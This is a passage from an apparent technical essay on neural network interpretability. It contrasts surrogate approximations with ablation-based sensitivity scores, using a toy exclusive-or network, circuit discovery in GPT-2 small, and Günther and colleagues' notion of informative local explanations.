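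This argument has a limit, because a surrogate can cover more than a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can treat everything after a hidden layer as a function of that layer's activations. Occlusion applied to h1 and h2 is then zero ablation, and the other seven methods also have versions for hidden layers. Transcoders likewise give a surrogate internal parts. A more important question is whether a good approximation that leaves out a component shows the effect of removing that component from the network.

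### Doing without a component and removing it

In the exclusive-or network, the two come apart. At the corners, h1 alone is enough to determine the output, which is 1 when h1 is 1 and 0 when h1 is 0 or 2. A surrogate that reads only h1 can therefore be perfect, and this is why h2 has a total index of 0. But the network itself makes large errors without h2:

| Version without h2 | Outputs at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Error relative to the variance |
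|---|---|---|
| Best surrogate that uses only h1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Network with h2 held at its average, 0.25 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3 |
| Network with h2 held at zero | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |

We don't need h2 as a source of information about the output, but the network needs it to calculate the output, because nothing else lowers the output at (1, 1). Without h2, the relative error is greater than 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0.5 and so explains nothing.

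The gap is this large because h2 depends on h1. At the corners, where the inputs are independent, the two fixed values of x1 gave errors of 1 and 2 against a minimum of 1. Hart and Gremaud describe a related effect for inputs that depend on each other. A surrogate may work with either of two such inputs removed, because the other can stand in for it, but fail with both removed. Components of a trained network usually depend on each other, since they process the same input. The mathematical case for merging the two routes is therefore weakest for experiments on these components, where researchers most want to rely on it.

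### When scores turn into a circuit

A sensitivity study becomes an approximation when researchers use its scores to select a circuit and say that the circuit explains the network. They usually score every component, keep those with large effects, ablate the rest, and check how closely the outputs match the original network's. The scores are measurements, but the remaining circuit is a simpler model meant to stand for the whole network.

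A circuit chosen from ablation scores can be wrong even when every score is right. Zero-ablating h2 has no effect at (1, 0). Someone who therefore kept only h1 would get the circuit in the last row of the table above, which is correct at three corners but gives 2 instead of 0 at (1, 1). The circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small also only roughly approximates the full model, since ablating the heads outside the circuit weakens the model's preference for the right name.

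Several circuits can also match a model's outputs perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that its model with two copies of the input, A and B, has three circuits with no error: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are interchangeable and any rule that treats them alike leaves them tied.

Forcing each copy to be 1 in turn shows which circuit is correct. A circuit without the forced copy predicts that the output will still equal the input, which is wrong whenever the input is 0, so only the circuit with both copies predicts every output correctly. As long as some explanation is correct on every query, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

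According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, once researchers specify an intervention, a component's effect is identifiable, meaning that the evidence singles out one answer. A large effect doesn't establish that the mechanism lies in that component, because other parts might also be enough to produce the behavior. This distinction helps locate the step from measurement to approximation, which researchers take when they use the measured effect to support the broader claim about where the mechanism lies.

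### What a local explanation reveals about the rest

If surrogates predict and sensitivity scores only measure, we might expect a local surrogate to tell us more than a sensitivity score about how the model behaves on other inputs. We can test this with Günther and colleagues' definition, under which an explanation is informative only if it makes the set of possible functions less complex.

Whether a gradient is informative depends on what people already know about the function. If they know that it is linear, its value and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. If they know only that it stays within a tiny distance ε of some linear function, it may have small, steep ripples, and the gradient might describe one of those. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative in this case. The idea of the proof is to take any function with the right output at x₀ and bend it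 only in a tiny region around x₀, until its gradient there matches too. This almost never affects its values at a finite set of other random inputs, so the gradient doesn't narrow down how the function behaves at those inputs.

A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Knowing the gradient at x₀ rules out trees with a boundary exactly there, but the remaining trees are as complex as before. Gradients are informative about polynomials whose degree and coefficients have known limits, but not about polynomials in general.

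LIME probably does no better for arbitrary differentiable functions. When it switches two features on and off, it uses the network's outputs at only four inputs, and someone could change another function to match the network at those four inputs while leaving it the same elsewhere. Günther and colleagues mention LIME as an approximate gradient method, though their analysis uses the plain gradient. So for someone who knows almost nothing about the function, calling an explanation a surrogate instead of a sensitivity score doesn't make it more informative. Most of what the explanation reveals about new inputs comes from the assumptions people add to it.

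Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could guarantee a surrogate for a whole region. Someone who learns that the exclusive-or network's output equals the sum of its inputs whenever that sum is between 0 and 1 knows the function on half of the square. A surrogate with a guarantee can therefore reveal more than an exact measurement at a single point, but the applicant or auditor has to trust whoever provides the guarantee or find a way to check it.

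Günther and colleagues conjecture that if a function has useful local explanations at every input, it must already be simple. They prove versions of this only for particular methods and classes of function. If the conjecture is right, neither route can give useful local explanations of a complicated function at every input.

The test is less suited to research on components. Someone who has all the weights already knows which function the network computes, so an explanation has no other candidates to rule out. By this standard, the owner of the weights would learn nothing from discovering that h2 cancels h1. The definition measures what an outsider learns about a hidden function, but much of the difficulty with large networks is that people who have the whole function still don't understand it.

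### Observations that would separate the two

One useful test of an explanation method is to apply it to networks that compute the same function with different internal parts. If the method always gives the same explanation, it describes the function and can be treated as a form of approximation. If the explanations differ, the method depends on how each network computes the function. This difference isn't evidence that the explanations are right, because a faulty method could respond to irrelevant differences.

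Researchers could also calculate, for many components of a real network, both the error of the best surrogate that leaves the component out and the damage from ablating it. If the two rankings mostly agreed, the distinction would matter little in practice, at least for finding important components. If many components were like h2, which a surrogate can leave out with little error even though ablating it does a lot of damage, that would be strong evidence against merging the routes. The best surrogate is hard to find for a large network, so the error of a fitted one would be only an upper limit on the best surrogate's error.

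Changing the experiment can reveal which kind of error is present. If a more flexible surrogate gives a different explanation and fits held-out inputs better, the earlier surrogate fit the model poorly. If a sensitivity score changes when the replacement value is an average or a value from another prompt instead of zero, the score depends on the choice of counterfactual, and a better fit wouldn't resolve that.

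The most direct test is to use single ablations to predict joint ones. If the sum of the separate effects correctly predicts the effects of new combinations, the list of scores works as a surrogate, and it matters little what people call it. With M and B both at 1, the sum wrongly predicts that removing both components will have no effect. In GPT-2 small, the effect of ablating the name circuit plus the effect of ablating the other heads overstates the effect of ablating all the heads by more than two-thirds, although both separate measurements are correct.
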